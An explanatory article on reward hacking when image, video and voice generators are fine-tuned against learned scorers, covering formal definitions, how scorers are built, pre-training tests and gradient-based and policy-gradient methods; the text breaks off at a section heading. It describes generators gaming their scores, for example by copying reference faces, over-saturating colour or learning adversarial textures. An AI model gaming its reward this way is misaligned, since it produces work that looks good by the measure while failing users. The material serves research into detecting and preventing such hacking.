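# Reward hacking when image, video and voice generators are fine-tuned against learned scores of quality or identity

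## What it means to fine-tune a generator against a learned score

Image, video and speech generators first learn to imitate a large collection of examples. Developers then often train them further, using a second network to rate each output and adjusting the generator to raise the ratings. This second stage is usually called reward fine-tuning. Its characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which training raises the ratings while the outputs get worse by the standard the ratings are meant to approximate.

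In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a generator that animates photographs so that the people in its videos would stay recognisable. They had a face-recognition network score how much the generated faces resembled the real person, and trained the generator to raise that score. With the face score as the only objective, similarity rose, but the faces became stiff copies of the input photo, with little expression and a poor response to the prompt. The recogniser made no obvious mistake, because a stiff copy of someone's face still shows that person.

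### From noise to image

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both build a picture gradually out of random noise. To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each value in the image). In the notation of Shen and colleagues the blend at noise level $t$ is

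$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so that almost nothing of the image survives at the highest level. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the blend and the noise level and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. A network that can do this at every level can also generate: it starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise that it predicts, and repeats the operation on the result until a clean image remains.

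A flow model predicts a velocity instead, that is, the direction and speed at which every value in the picture should change. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, let time run from $t=1$ (noise) to $t=0$ (the finished image) and give the update

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1}-t_i)\,v_\theta(x_i;t_i,c),$$

with $c$ for the prompt in numerical form. Take a single pixel, with made-up numbers. It starts at a noise value of 0.9, its right value is 0.1, and the network outputs a constant velocity of 0.8. Four steps of length 0.25 each subtract 0.2, and the pixel passes through 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on its way to 0.1. A real network has no access to the right value. At each step it heads for the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one, which is a vague average at the start, when nearly anything fits,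 and a sharper one later. Layout therefore settles early, and fine detail, including much of what makes a face recognisable, settles late. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps per image in their experiments; Shen and colleagues trained on a sped-up video model that needs only 8.

*Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes flow models, which follow an ordinary differential equation in which the starting noise determines the result, from diffusion models, which follow a stochastic one that adds fresh noise along the way. The distinction is less sharp in practice. McAllister and colleagues treat flow matching as one form of diffusion, and the same trained network can be sampled either way.

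The more important difference for reward hacking is that the original training constantly corrects every feature of the output. It does so because, as McAllister and colleagues point out, one particular flow minimises the original loss for a given set of training images. Reward fine-tuning removes that correction. A reward for legible lettering doesn't constrain the background, skin or lighting, so these can drift, or get worse if that happens to help the lettering.

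### Scores in place of right answers

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a photograph has become more beautiful or its lighting more expressive. McAllister and colleagues conclude that nobody can write such goals down as a loss function, so developers use a scorer, a learned network whose output serves as the reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) divide the common rewards into two groups and find problems with both. Scorers such as ImageReward learn from a finite set of human preferences and are accurate only on images that resemble that set. Other rewards test a single attribute, such as whether a text-recognition system can read the lettering on a shop sign, and do not rate the rest of the picture.

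Face similarity also tests a single attribute, and it rests on embeddings. An embedding is the vector (a list of numbers) that a network assigns to an input. A face recogniser such as ArcFace learns to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. The standard way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

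which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling the length of either one changes nothing. *UMO* (2025), which deals with still images, takes as its reward the cosine similarity between the embedding of the generated face and that of the reference image, the photo in which the user shows whose face should appear. For a video one can average over the frames. To give a sense of the scale, the larger Wan 2.2 video model, before any reward fine-tuning, averaged 0.578 against the input photos in Shen and colleagues' test of 600 scenes with small faces.

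Whatever the scorer, the training objective has the same form. Write $f_\theta(\epsilon;c)$ for the image that the generator makes from noise $\epsilon$ and prompt $c$, and $\tilde R$ for the score. Fine-tuning then looks for the weights with the highest average score:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon}\big[\tilde R(f_\theta(\epsilon;c))\big].$$

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides these fine-tuning methods by whether they use the scorer's gradient, which describes how each small change to the image would change the score. Direct reward backpropagation passes that gradient back through the sampling steps into the generator's weights. Policy-gradient fine-tuning samples outputs, scores them and makes the better-scored ones more likely, without using the scorer's gradient.

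### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, a very strict one, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A score and a true objective form a hackable pair if they rank even one pair of policies (here, generators) in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. Suppose it earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2.

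Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a score passes this test only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the score or the objective is constant. By that standard, practically every scorer of images or voices is hackable, which may well be true but does not help anyone choose one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to the model that training starts from. In terms of generators, write $J(p,R)$ for the average value of $R$ over the outputs of a generator $p$, and $p_0$ for the original model, the frozen generator as it was before reward fine-tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues first require the score to be a reasonable proxy, meaning that it correlates positively with the true objective $R$ on the outputs of the original model. Such a score is hackable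 if

$$J(p,R) < J(p_0,R)\quad\text{for some}\quad p\in\arg\max_{p'} J(p',\tilde R).$$

The inequality means that a generator that is optimal for the score does worse on the true objective than the original model. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training on the true objective with its sign reversed, which would also make the generator worse, but which nobody would call training on a proxy. The original model sets the threshold because anyone who ends up below it would have done better not to fine-tune. He et al. apply the same inequality to image generators but leave out the correlation requirement.

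A good proxy can still be hackable. In an example with invented numbers, a user supplies a photo and asks for a video of that person laughing, and the original model produces three kinds of result.

| Result | Share of the original model's outputs | Face similarity (the score) | Value to the user (the true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughs, but looks like someone else | 50% | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Laughs and looks right | 48% | 0.70 | 1.0 |
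| Frozen copy of the photo | 2% | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The score and the value correlate at about 0.84 on these outputs because frozen copies are so rare. Training that moves outputs from the first row to the second raises both. But the third row has the highest score, and a generator that makes only frozen copies averages 0.95 on similarity and 0.1 on value, down from an average value of 0.63 before fine-tuning. Following earlier experiments in reinforcement learning, Skalse and colleagues draw this pattern as a curve in which the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising.

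"Hackable" describes what happens at the score's optimum. Training usually stops well short of it, so a hackable score can still be useful, and the practical question is how far one can optimize it. Some papers also define hacking more broadly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a rise in score without a corresponding gain in perceptual quality as hacking, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues would require a loss.

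### What "worse" means when only people can judge

Laidlaw and colleagues could test their definition because they worked mostly in simulators, where a program computes the true objective. In a traffic simulation, the score was average speed and the objective was a short total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up the traffic already on the motorway and left everyone else waiting. For chatbots they had no such program, so they used a larger reward model in place of the true objective. They did not train on the larger model directly because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

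The true objective for images, video and voices is available only as far as people can report it, which puts them in the same position as chatbots or a worse one. One workable way to judge a fine-tuned generator is to show people its outputs alongside the original model's for the same prompts, and to call it worse if it loses more often than it wins. Shen and colleagues ran such a study with 96 volunteers and 50 input images. They asked separately about identity, visual quality, agreement with the text and amount of motion, and allowed "no preference" as an answer. Their final method, with its safeguards in place, won on identity and came out about even on the rest. Asking separately was useful because a large gain in likeness could have hidden a loss of movement in a single overall vote, and how much movement one should give up for likeness depends on who is watching and what the video is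 for.

Votes also differ from the averages in the formal definition. A generator that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and much worse on the other 40% wins the vote, but its average value may well have fallen. Any claim that training hacked or did not hack a score therefore holds only for the people, prompts and questions in the test.

### Scorer error and incomplete target

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey that covers text models as well as visual ones, trace the failure to compression. People care about many things at once, a score squeezes them into one number, and very different outputs can then receive the same rating. They write the gap as the true objective minus the score, $R-\tilde R$. It helps to split that gap. Let $Q$ be the quantity that the score is supposed to measure, such as beauty or identity, and put all three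 on a common scale. Then

$$R-\tilde R = (R-Q) + (Q-\tilde R).$$

The bracket $Q-\tilde R$ is scorer error, which arises when the score incorrectly measures the quantity it is meant to measure. Even if the score measures that quantity correctly, the target can be incomplete because the quantity is only part of what people wanted, and the bracket $R-Q$ represents this gap.

Over-saturated colour is a case of scorer error. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a scorer that predicts which images people will prefer. The score rose, but the images became over-saturated and, on their own inspection, stopped looking real. They also tested scorers on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect. HPS rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than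 chance, and a widely used aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. These pairs test for broken structure rather than garish colour, so the results show a further weakness in the scorers but do not explain the over-saturation.

A generator can get a high score by copying a face when the score measures only part of the request. *MoCha* (2026), which replaces one character in a video with another, describes and guards against a hack in which the model pastes the reference image into the video. A face recogniser correctly gives the result a high score, but that score doesn't measure the requested scene, movement or expression.

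The distinction is an organising device, not established terminology, but it determines which checks and remedies can work. A second scorer of the same quantity, not used in training, can expose the first scorer's errors if it makes different ones. It is little help against a copied face, which a second recogniser will accept as readily as the first. Better preference data might correct a scorer that favours garish colour, but a more accurate recogniser would still not lower the score for the missing laugh. Work on identity has therefore kept the recogniser and changed other parts of the training setup. *MoCha* adds a penalty for pixel differences from the real video. *AnyPhoto* (2026) sometimes swaps the reference face in its training data for another photo of the same person, and Shen and colleagues compare each generated face with all the frames of a real video rather than one image.

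The border between scorer error and an incomplete target is not sharp. If HPS is described as a measure of colourfulness, its error becomes an incomplete target. Face copying probably also involves some scorer error. A recogniser that ignored pose and expression completely would rate a laughing face and a frozen one alike, so training would not particularly favour the copy. Shen and colleagues report that comparison with a single image does encourage copying, which suggests that a matching pose and expression raise the similarity score somewhat. A generator might also produce images that fool the recogniser outright. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* likens reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image swing a classifier's output without adding meaningful content. If a generator raised its face score that way, the face need not look like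 the right person at all, and a second recogniser would have a good chance of catching it.

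## How scores of quality, likeness and identity are built, and how to test one before using it

What a scorer responds to depends on its training examples, especially on which differences between them changed the right answer. Differences that never changed it may have no effect on the score, or may affect it by accident. Most scorers also build on a large network that someone else trained for a more general purpose, and they miss the differences that network misses.

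### Aesthetic predictors

The general network is often CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions, so that a picture's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Captions rarely mention how many fingers a hand has, so this training probably does little to make the image embedding encode that number.

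The LAION aesthetic predictor turns CLIP's embedding of an image into a rating. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes version 2, which keeps CLIP frozen and trains five added layers to output a single number. Training minimises a regression loss such as $(g(e(x))-y)^2$, where $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $g$ is the added layers and $y$ is the average rating that people gave the image, from 1 to 10. This formula does not include the prompt, so the score does not fall when a beautiful image shows the wrong thing.

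Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography competition site, where each picture averaged about 210 votes. Most of the rest came from an early version of Stable Diffusion and were rated by AI enthusiasts, usually with one vote per image. The regression treats all these ratings as the same quantity, although competition voters judged photos within a theme, with lower scores overall for themes such as fear, and the enthusiasts rated each image on its own.

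The predictor tends to score realistic art higher than abstract art. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 works of art, the median score was 5.87 for realism and 4.96 for abstract expressionism. Of 214 works by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès, 208 reached 6.5, a common threshold for "high-quality" images, but only one of 762 Picassos did. The score is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants a cubist portrait. Taylor and colleagues suggest that realism may score higher because the training data contained many photographs.

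### Preference models and the Bradley-Terry loss

HPS, PickScore and ImageReward learn from choices instead of ratings. An annotator sees two images for the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns a number $r(x,c)$ to each image $x$ with prompt $c$ and sets the probability that people prefer $x_1$ to $x_2$ at

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

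Let $x_w$ be the image that the annotator chose and $x_l$ the other one. Training then minimises the loss that Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give as the standard one:

$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)\big].$$

If the chosen image leads by 1 point, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A lead of 3 points raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. If the rejected image leads by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the model mostly in response to the pairs it gets wrong. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP. The HPS score is 100 times the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt, so cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 give scores one point apart.

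The loss depends only on differences in score between images for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 28 for a portrait and 25 for a street scene does not mean the portrait is better.

When viewers disagree, a generator that maximises the score will also produce only what the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer a glossy version of an image and 40% a matte one. The best-fitting score for the glossy version is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so the generator will produce gloss every time. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that these scorers assume one pattern of preferences for all prompts and contents.

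These scores can miss errors such as wrong counts, missing attributes, distorted anatomy and misplaced objects, according to Kao and colleagues. One alternative is to have a general vision-language model judge outputs against a list of criteria. Kao and colleagues report that, without any training on preferences, such judges can be up to 10% worse than preference models at predicting people's choices in the HPS and PickScore data. However, preference models trained on those datasets have an advantage in this comparison.

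That advantage arises because the comparisons constrain the score only near the images that annotators saw. Suppose that contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1, lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in all the training pairs, and that people usually choose the image with more of it. A score that keeps rising with contrast up to 1 fits these choices perfectly, even if everyone would hate an image at 0.9. Fine-tuning against that score pushes the generator toward such images.

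Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, point out that the earlier models learned mainly from the outputs of Stable Diffusion and its variants, with no high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the quality range. Their dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and adds newer generators and 57,759 photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs taken from users of the image generator Midjourney. Their scorer, HPSv3, builds on a larger vision-language model and predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score. A wide spread pulls the predicted preference towards 50%, so an unreliable label harms training less.

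Broader training data makes a scorer reliable on a wider range of outputs, but not on all of them. Ma and colleagues kept only the photographs that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of each category, so the new scorer may well share some of the older one's biases. Some methods keep retraining the scorer on the generator's latest outputs during fine-tuning.

The same scorer can look useful or nearly worthless depending on the test images. In *Social Reward* (2024), the LAION predictor matched people's choices on 72.6% of pairs from the HPSv2 data but only 55% to 57% on three other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

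### General measures of image similarity

LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two images look, passes both through a network that learned to classify pictures and compares the internal features:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_\ell \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_\ell\odot\big(\phi_\ell(x)_{hw}-\phi_\ell(y)_{hw}\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi_\ell(x)_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$ in layer $\ell$, and $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the height and width of that layer. The developers fitted the weights $w_\ell$ to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS compares features position by position, so moving a person across the frame can produce a large difference, while replacing them with a stranger in the same pose and light may produce a small one. It therefore suits checks for blur or compression much better than checks of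 identity.

Cosine similarity between two CLIP image embeddings does not depend on exact positions in the images. But photos of two different women in red coats could share a caption, and nothing in CLIP's training would then push their embeddings apart. DINO is a family of networks that learn from images alone and are trained to give similar embeddings to different crops and altered versions of the same picture. Colour and brightness affect the embeddings less because some of the alterations change them. The background probably still has some effect, because two crops of one photo usually share it.

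### Face recognisers and speaker encoders

Training a face recogniser requires many photos of each person, with labels. ArcFace, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the task as classification. During training, every identity $j$ has a direction in the embedding space, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between that direction and the embedding of the current photo. With $y$ for the correct identity, the loss for one photo is

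$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}} .$$

Adding the margin $m$, usually 0.5 radians (about 28.6°), to the correct angle makes the task harder, and $s$, usually 64, enlarges the differences. After training, developers discard the directions and keep the network that produces the embeddings.

This loss separates people, but it does not force every photo of one person onto the same point. If a photo lies 30° from its correct direction and 100,000 other identities are at right angles to it, the margin raises the angle to 58.6°, whose cosine is 0.52. The loss is still below one billionth, so there is almost nothing left to correct. Two such photos of the same person can coincide, with a cosine similarity of 1, or lie up to 60° apart, with a similarity of 0.5. Anything that affects where a photo falls within that range can raise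 the score without changing whose face it is.

Pose, expression and lighting are obvious candidates for such traces. There is an additional reason to expect traces of hair, since people often keep a hairstyle across many photos and it then helps to classify them. The formula shows only that such traces can exist, so one has to measure how strong they are in a particular recogniser.

In *ID-Aligner*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) cropped the reference and generated images to the face before computing a face-similarity reward. Cropping removes the body, so a twisted arm cannot lower the score. They therefore added a separate scorer for body structure. For its training data, they extracted the pose from real photos of people, distorted it at random and had a generator produce bodies to match. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the scorer to rate the natural bodies above the distorted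 ones.

Speaker encoders apply the same principle to voices, and developers commonly train them with a similar margin loss. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on WavLM-large, a speech network further trained for speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings come from the same person). The reward is the cosine similarity between the generated and reference recordings, rescaled to between 0 and 1 as $(\cos+1)/2$. It doesn't measure whether the words are correct, so Inworld adds a speech recogniser's error rate. Inworld also adds DNSMOS, which predicts how people would rate the audio quality.

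Recordings of one speaker often share a microphone and a room, which can affect a voice embedding just as hair can affect a face embedding. Inworld found that similarity to the reference rose from 0.495 to 0.535 when the component that turns the model's output into sound also received the reference recording. Inworld attributes the gain to better replication of the speaker, but part of it could come from a closer match to the recording conditions.

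### ID-Sim

*ID-Sim* (Chae, Kolkin and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a similarity score meant to stay steady when the context changes and drop when the identity changes slightly. It defines identity by visible shape, texture and colour, so two factory-identical screwdrivers count as the same, while a chair counts as different once it is repainted and a kitten once it has grown into a cat. This definition therefore differs from human identity, which survives ageing.

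The training data consists of 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor image, a positive that shows the same object and a negative that shows a similar one. A third of the triplets contain only real photos. In another third, an image editor created the positive by placing the object in a new context, and in the remaining third it created the negative by altering the object. Chae and colleagues started from DINOv3 and trained only a small number of added weights. Their loss is lower when an anchor is closer to its positive than to the negatives, both across whole images and across local patches. Patches can match in any position, so the object may move or turn.

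Adding edited images raised the score on a validation set from 0.890 with real photos alone to 0.937 with edited positives, and to 0.965 with edited negatives as well.

For the main test they used seven datasets that had no part in the training and compared ID-Sim with seven other metrics, including LPIPS, CLIP and DINOv3. ID-Sim came out ahead in 48 of 49 comparisons. These are some of the results with patch features:

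| Task | Measure | DINOv3 | ID-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match shop photos of clothes to consumers' photos | mean average precision | 0.407 | 0.797 |
| Find the same household object | mean average precision | 0.583 | 0.791 |
| Re-identify pets | mean average precision | 0.785 | 0.845 |
| Choose which of two objects matches a third | accuracy | 0.656 | 0.819 |

Mean average precision measures how close to the top of a ranking the right matches appear, and 1 is perfect. The gain was largest for clothes, where the setting changes most between the two photos.

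ID-Sim's results against prompted vision-language models were more mixed. On 2,000 examples with new human labels for "same object" or "different object", ID-Sim reached an average precision of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the best of these models. On a second benchmark, its correlation with human ratings was 0.697, about the same as Gemini's 0.70 and below GPT-4o's 0.748, although GPT-4o had the benchmark's own detailed instructions.

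Chae and colleagues also changed the identity of 100 objects together with their background, viewpoint or lighting, and used regression to estimate how much each change lowered each similarity score. CLIP and LPIPS were the least sensitive to changes of identity. DINOv3 was steady under new viewpoints and lighting but more sensitive to the background. ID-Sim reacted strongly to identity and weakly to context, though lighting affected it slightly more than it affected DINOv3, because ID-Sim keeps colour as a cue.

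An identity reward should behave this way, but the training and test sets cover objects, artworks, clothes and animals, not human faces. The results also cover only existing images, not images from a generator trained against ID-Sim.

### A matched-pair test before training

A developer can look for such weaknesses before fine-tuning by scoring pairs of images that differ only in the property of interest, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right one scores higher. Hong and colleagues tested several scorers this way on 202 pairs. The developer then keeps the property fixed, changes things that should not matter, such as blur or pose, and records how far the score moves. The pairs should include outputs of the generator to be trained and examples of shortcuts that training might produce.

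It is hard to change only one property of an image when testing how a score responds to it. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made graded edits to single images and scored them with the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. To vary body width, Xu stretched or squeezed the torso. The scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) but had almost no correlation with width itself (0.004), so the test measured the effect of distortion rather than width. Xu concludes that a valid edit must preserve the composition and add no artefacts, and that the change in the property must be measured independently.

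A control edit can reveal this kind of mistake. Xu made the skin lighter or darker in 210 photos of real faces, and scores from both the LAION predictor and PickScore fell with either change. When Xu applied the same shift to everything except the skin, the scores fell by 0.81 and 1.22 times as much, respectively, and neither ratio differed reliably from 1. The drop therefore came from altering the photo and had little to do with skin. In another control, PickScore rose when Xu blurred the images strongly, which is a warning for anyone who plans to train on it.

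A test can also give opposite results on generated and real images. The LAION predictor scored darker skin clearly higher on faces generated by SDXL, but lower on real faces, by a much smaller margin. Xu attributes the first result to the way SDXL renders different skin tones and recommends testing on real photos. But the images scored during fine-tuning are generated ones, so both tests are worth running.

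Even a small average difference in scores can bias selection, because selection depends on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are. On the SDXL faces, the average HPSv2 scores for lighter and darker skin differed by less than 0.003, yet always keeping the highest-scoring of four images shifted the selected skin tone by 14° on a standard scale, about half a grade of skin type.

In this example with invented numbers, a developer wants portraits of a given person laughing and plans to use face similarity as the reward. For each of 100 people, there is a reference image with a neutral expression and four test images, two of the person and two of a lookalike. In each pair, one image has the same pose and lighting as the reference, and the other shows the subject laughing in different light. The average similarity to the reference is 0.74 for the person in the reference pose and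 lighting, 0.58 for the person laughing, 0.46 for the lookalike in the reference pose and lighting, and 0.34 for the lookalike laughing.

| Right member | Wrong member | Right member scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Person, laughing | Lookalike, laughing | 93 of 100 |
| Person, laughing | Lookalike, reference pose | 71 of 100 |
| Person, laughing | Person, reference pose | 4 of 100 |

The recogniser looks dependable when everyone is laughing. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 86% to 97%. When the lookalike has the same pose and lighting as the reference, the recogniser gets only 71 pairs right, with an interval of about 61% to 79%. In the other 29 pairs, it wrongly scores the lookalike above the right person.

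A perfect recogniser would score two images of the right person equally, but here the image that ignores the request wins 96 times. Among the laughing images, showing the right person raises the average score by 0.24, and for that person, copying the pose and lighting raises it by another 0.16. A generator could therefore gain two-thirds as much from copying as from likeness, so it would be wise for the developer to change the reward before training.

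A good result would apply only to the kinds of pairs in the test. Fine-tuning moves the generator towards images that nobody thought to include, so the developer should build new pairs from the generator's outputs during training.

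## How each fine-tuning method turns a score into changes in the generator

A scorer rates a finished image, but fine-tuning has to change weights that the generator used dozens of times to make that image. Direct reward backpropagation uses the scorer's gradient to change them, while policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the scores. Both methods try to maximize the average score, so both can lead the generator to exploit the same weakness in a scorer. They differ in speed, and perhaps in which weaknesses the generator exploits first.

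### Following the scorer's gradient

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which treats the whole sampling process as one differentiable function. Sampling starts from noise $x_T$ and ends with the finished image $x_0$. Each denoising step is $x_{t-1}=F_t(x_t,\theta)$, where the weights $\theta$ are the same in every step and the prompt is left out of the notation.

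DRaFT generates an image, computes its score $r$ and the scorer's gradient $\partial r/\partial x_0$, and then works backwards through the steps. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial \theta},\qquad \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}=\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial F_{t-1}}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

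Each term in the sum covers one denoising step. From left to right, its factors describe how the score changes with the image, how the image changes with that step's output, and how that output changes with the weights. Training adds up the terms and moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.

The long product in the middle can make the gradient very large. Suppose an invented generator has a single pixel and 50 steps, each of which computes $x_{t-1}=1.1\,x_t+\theta$. A small change to $\theta$ in the last step passes straight into the image, so that step contributes 1 to $dx_0/d\theta$. The same change in the first step grows by 10% at each of the 49 steps that follow, so that step contributes about 107. The first and noisiest step therefore has the most influence on the update. Clark and colleagues, who also used 50 steps, found that gradients can explode when they pass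 through all of them.

DRaFT-K treats the noisy image $x_K$ as fixed and keeps only the gradient terms for the last $K$ steps. This saves computation and also raised the score faster for the same number of updates. Setting $K=1$, so that the gradient passes through only the final step, improved the score most for a given amount of computation. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to the finished image several times, has the network remove it each time, and sums the gradients. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1.

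ReFL, a slightly older method, was introduced with the ImageReward scorer. It stops denoising at a random point near the end (within the last 20 of 50 steps, in Clark and colleagues' version) and has the network predict the clean image in a single step. The scorer rates that prediction, and the gradient passes back through that step only. When the random point is the last step, ReFL and DRaFT-1 are identical.

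Truncation probably affects what the generator learns first. Layout has settled by the last step, so changes there can raise the score mostly through fine detail and perhaps small shifts in colour. But all steps share the same weights, so an update computed from the last step also alters the earlier ones, and truncated training can still change the whole image.

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, with 45 prompts that each named a common animal. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient methods they compared it with. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually collapsed to producing very similar, high-scoring pictures.

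### The resemblance to an adversarial attack

An attack on an image classifier starts from the same quantity as DRaFT. The attacker computes the gradient $g$ of the classifier's output with respect to the image, then looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the output. For small changes,

$$r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)+g\cdot\delta .$$

If each value in the image can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the output rises most when every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own slope $g_i$. The total rise is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so this sum can be large even if every slope is tiny. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 is about one brightness level out of 256, a change nobody could see, but with an average slope size of 0.0001 it raises the output by 0.31.

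DRaFT computes the same $g$ but changes weights instead of pixels. Let $J=\partial x_0/\partial\theta$ describe how the image responds to the weights. An update of size $\eta$ along the gradient then changes the image by approximately

$$\delta\approx\eta\,JJ^{\top}g .$$

The attacker can use $g$ directly, but in fine-tuning $JJ^{\top}$ first filters it, leaving only changes that the generator's weights can produce. Training also averages over many prompts and starting noises, so the generator learns a pattern only if it raises the score on many images. These two limits make it hard to learn invisible noise tailored to one picture, but they don't rule out a texture that falsely raises the score on nearly every picture. Clark and colleagues list generating adversarial examples among DRaFT's uses.

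### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Policy-gradient fine-tuning needs only the score, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient, such as a program that counts objects. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, use the same formulation. At each step the generator sees the prompt $c$, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$, and its decision is the next image, $x_{t-1}$. It draws this image from a distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction. The reward is zero until the image is finished and equals the score afterwards. The gradient of the average score is then

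$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

In words, the method looks at the random choices that led to each image and makes them more likely in proportion to the score.

A single pixel shows why this works. Suppose that in the last step the network predicts a value of 0.5 and the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One sample lands on 0.6 and scores 0.8, and another lands on 0.4 and scores 0.6. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is the sample minus the prediction, divided by the variance, which gives +10 and −10. Weighting these derivatives by the scores and averaging them gives $(0.8\times10-0.6\times10)/2=1$. This matches the scorer's slope between the two samples, where the score rises by 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the method recovered the slope without differentiating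 the scorer.

A real image has hundreds of thousands of values, which all receive random changes at once, but the image gets only one score. The estimate is therefore very noisy and takes many samples, which explains much of DRaFT's advantage in speed. It is also an average slope over the range of the added noise, so a very narrow peak in the score would have little effect on it.

In practice, training uses an advantage instead of the raw score. The advantage is the score minus a typical score, usually divided by the spread of scores, so images that score below the typical level become less likely. DDPO uses a running average for each prompt as the typical score. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million prompts and saw few of them often enough to keep such averages, so they used the average of each batch.

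Most of these methods also use each sample for more than one update. To do so, they track the ratio $w$ between the probability of a decision under the current weights and its probability under the weights that made it, and they maximise

$$\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Once a good decision has become $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain until the generator draws new samples.

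### Comparing images within a group

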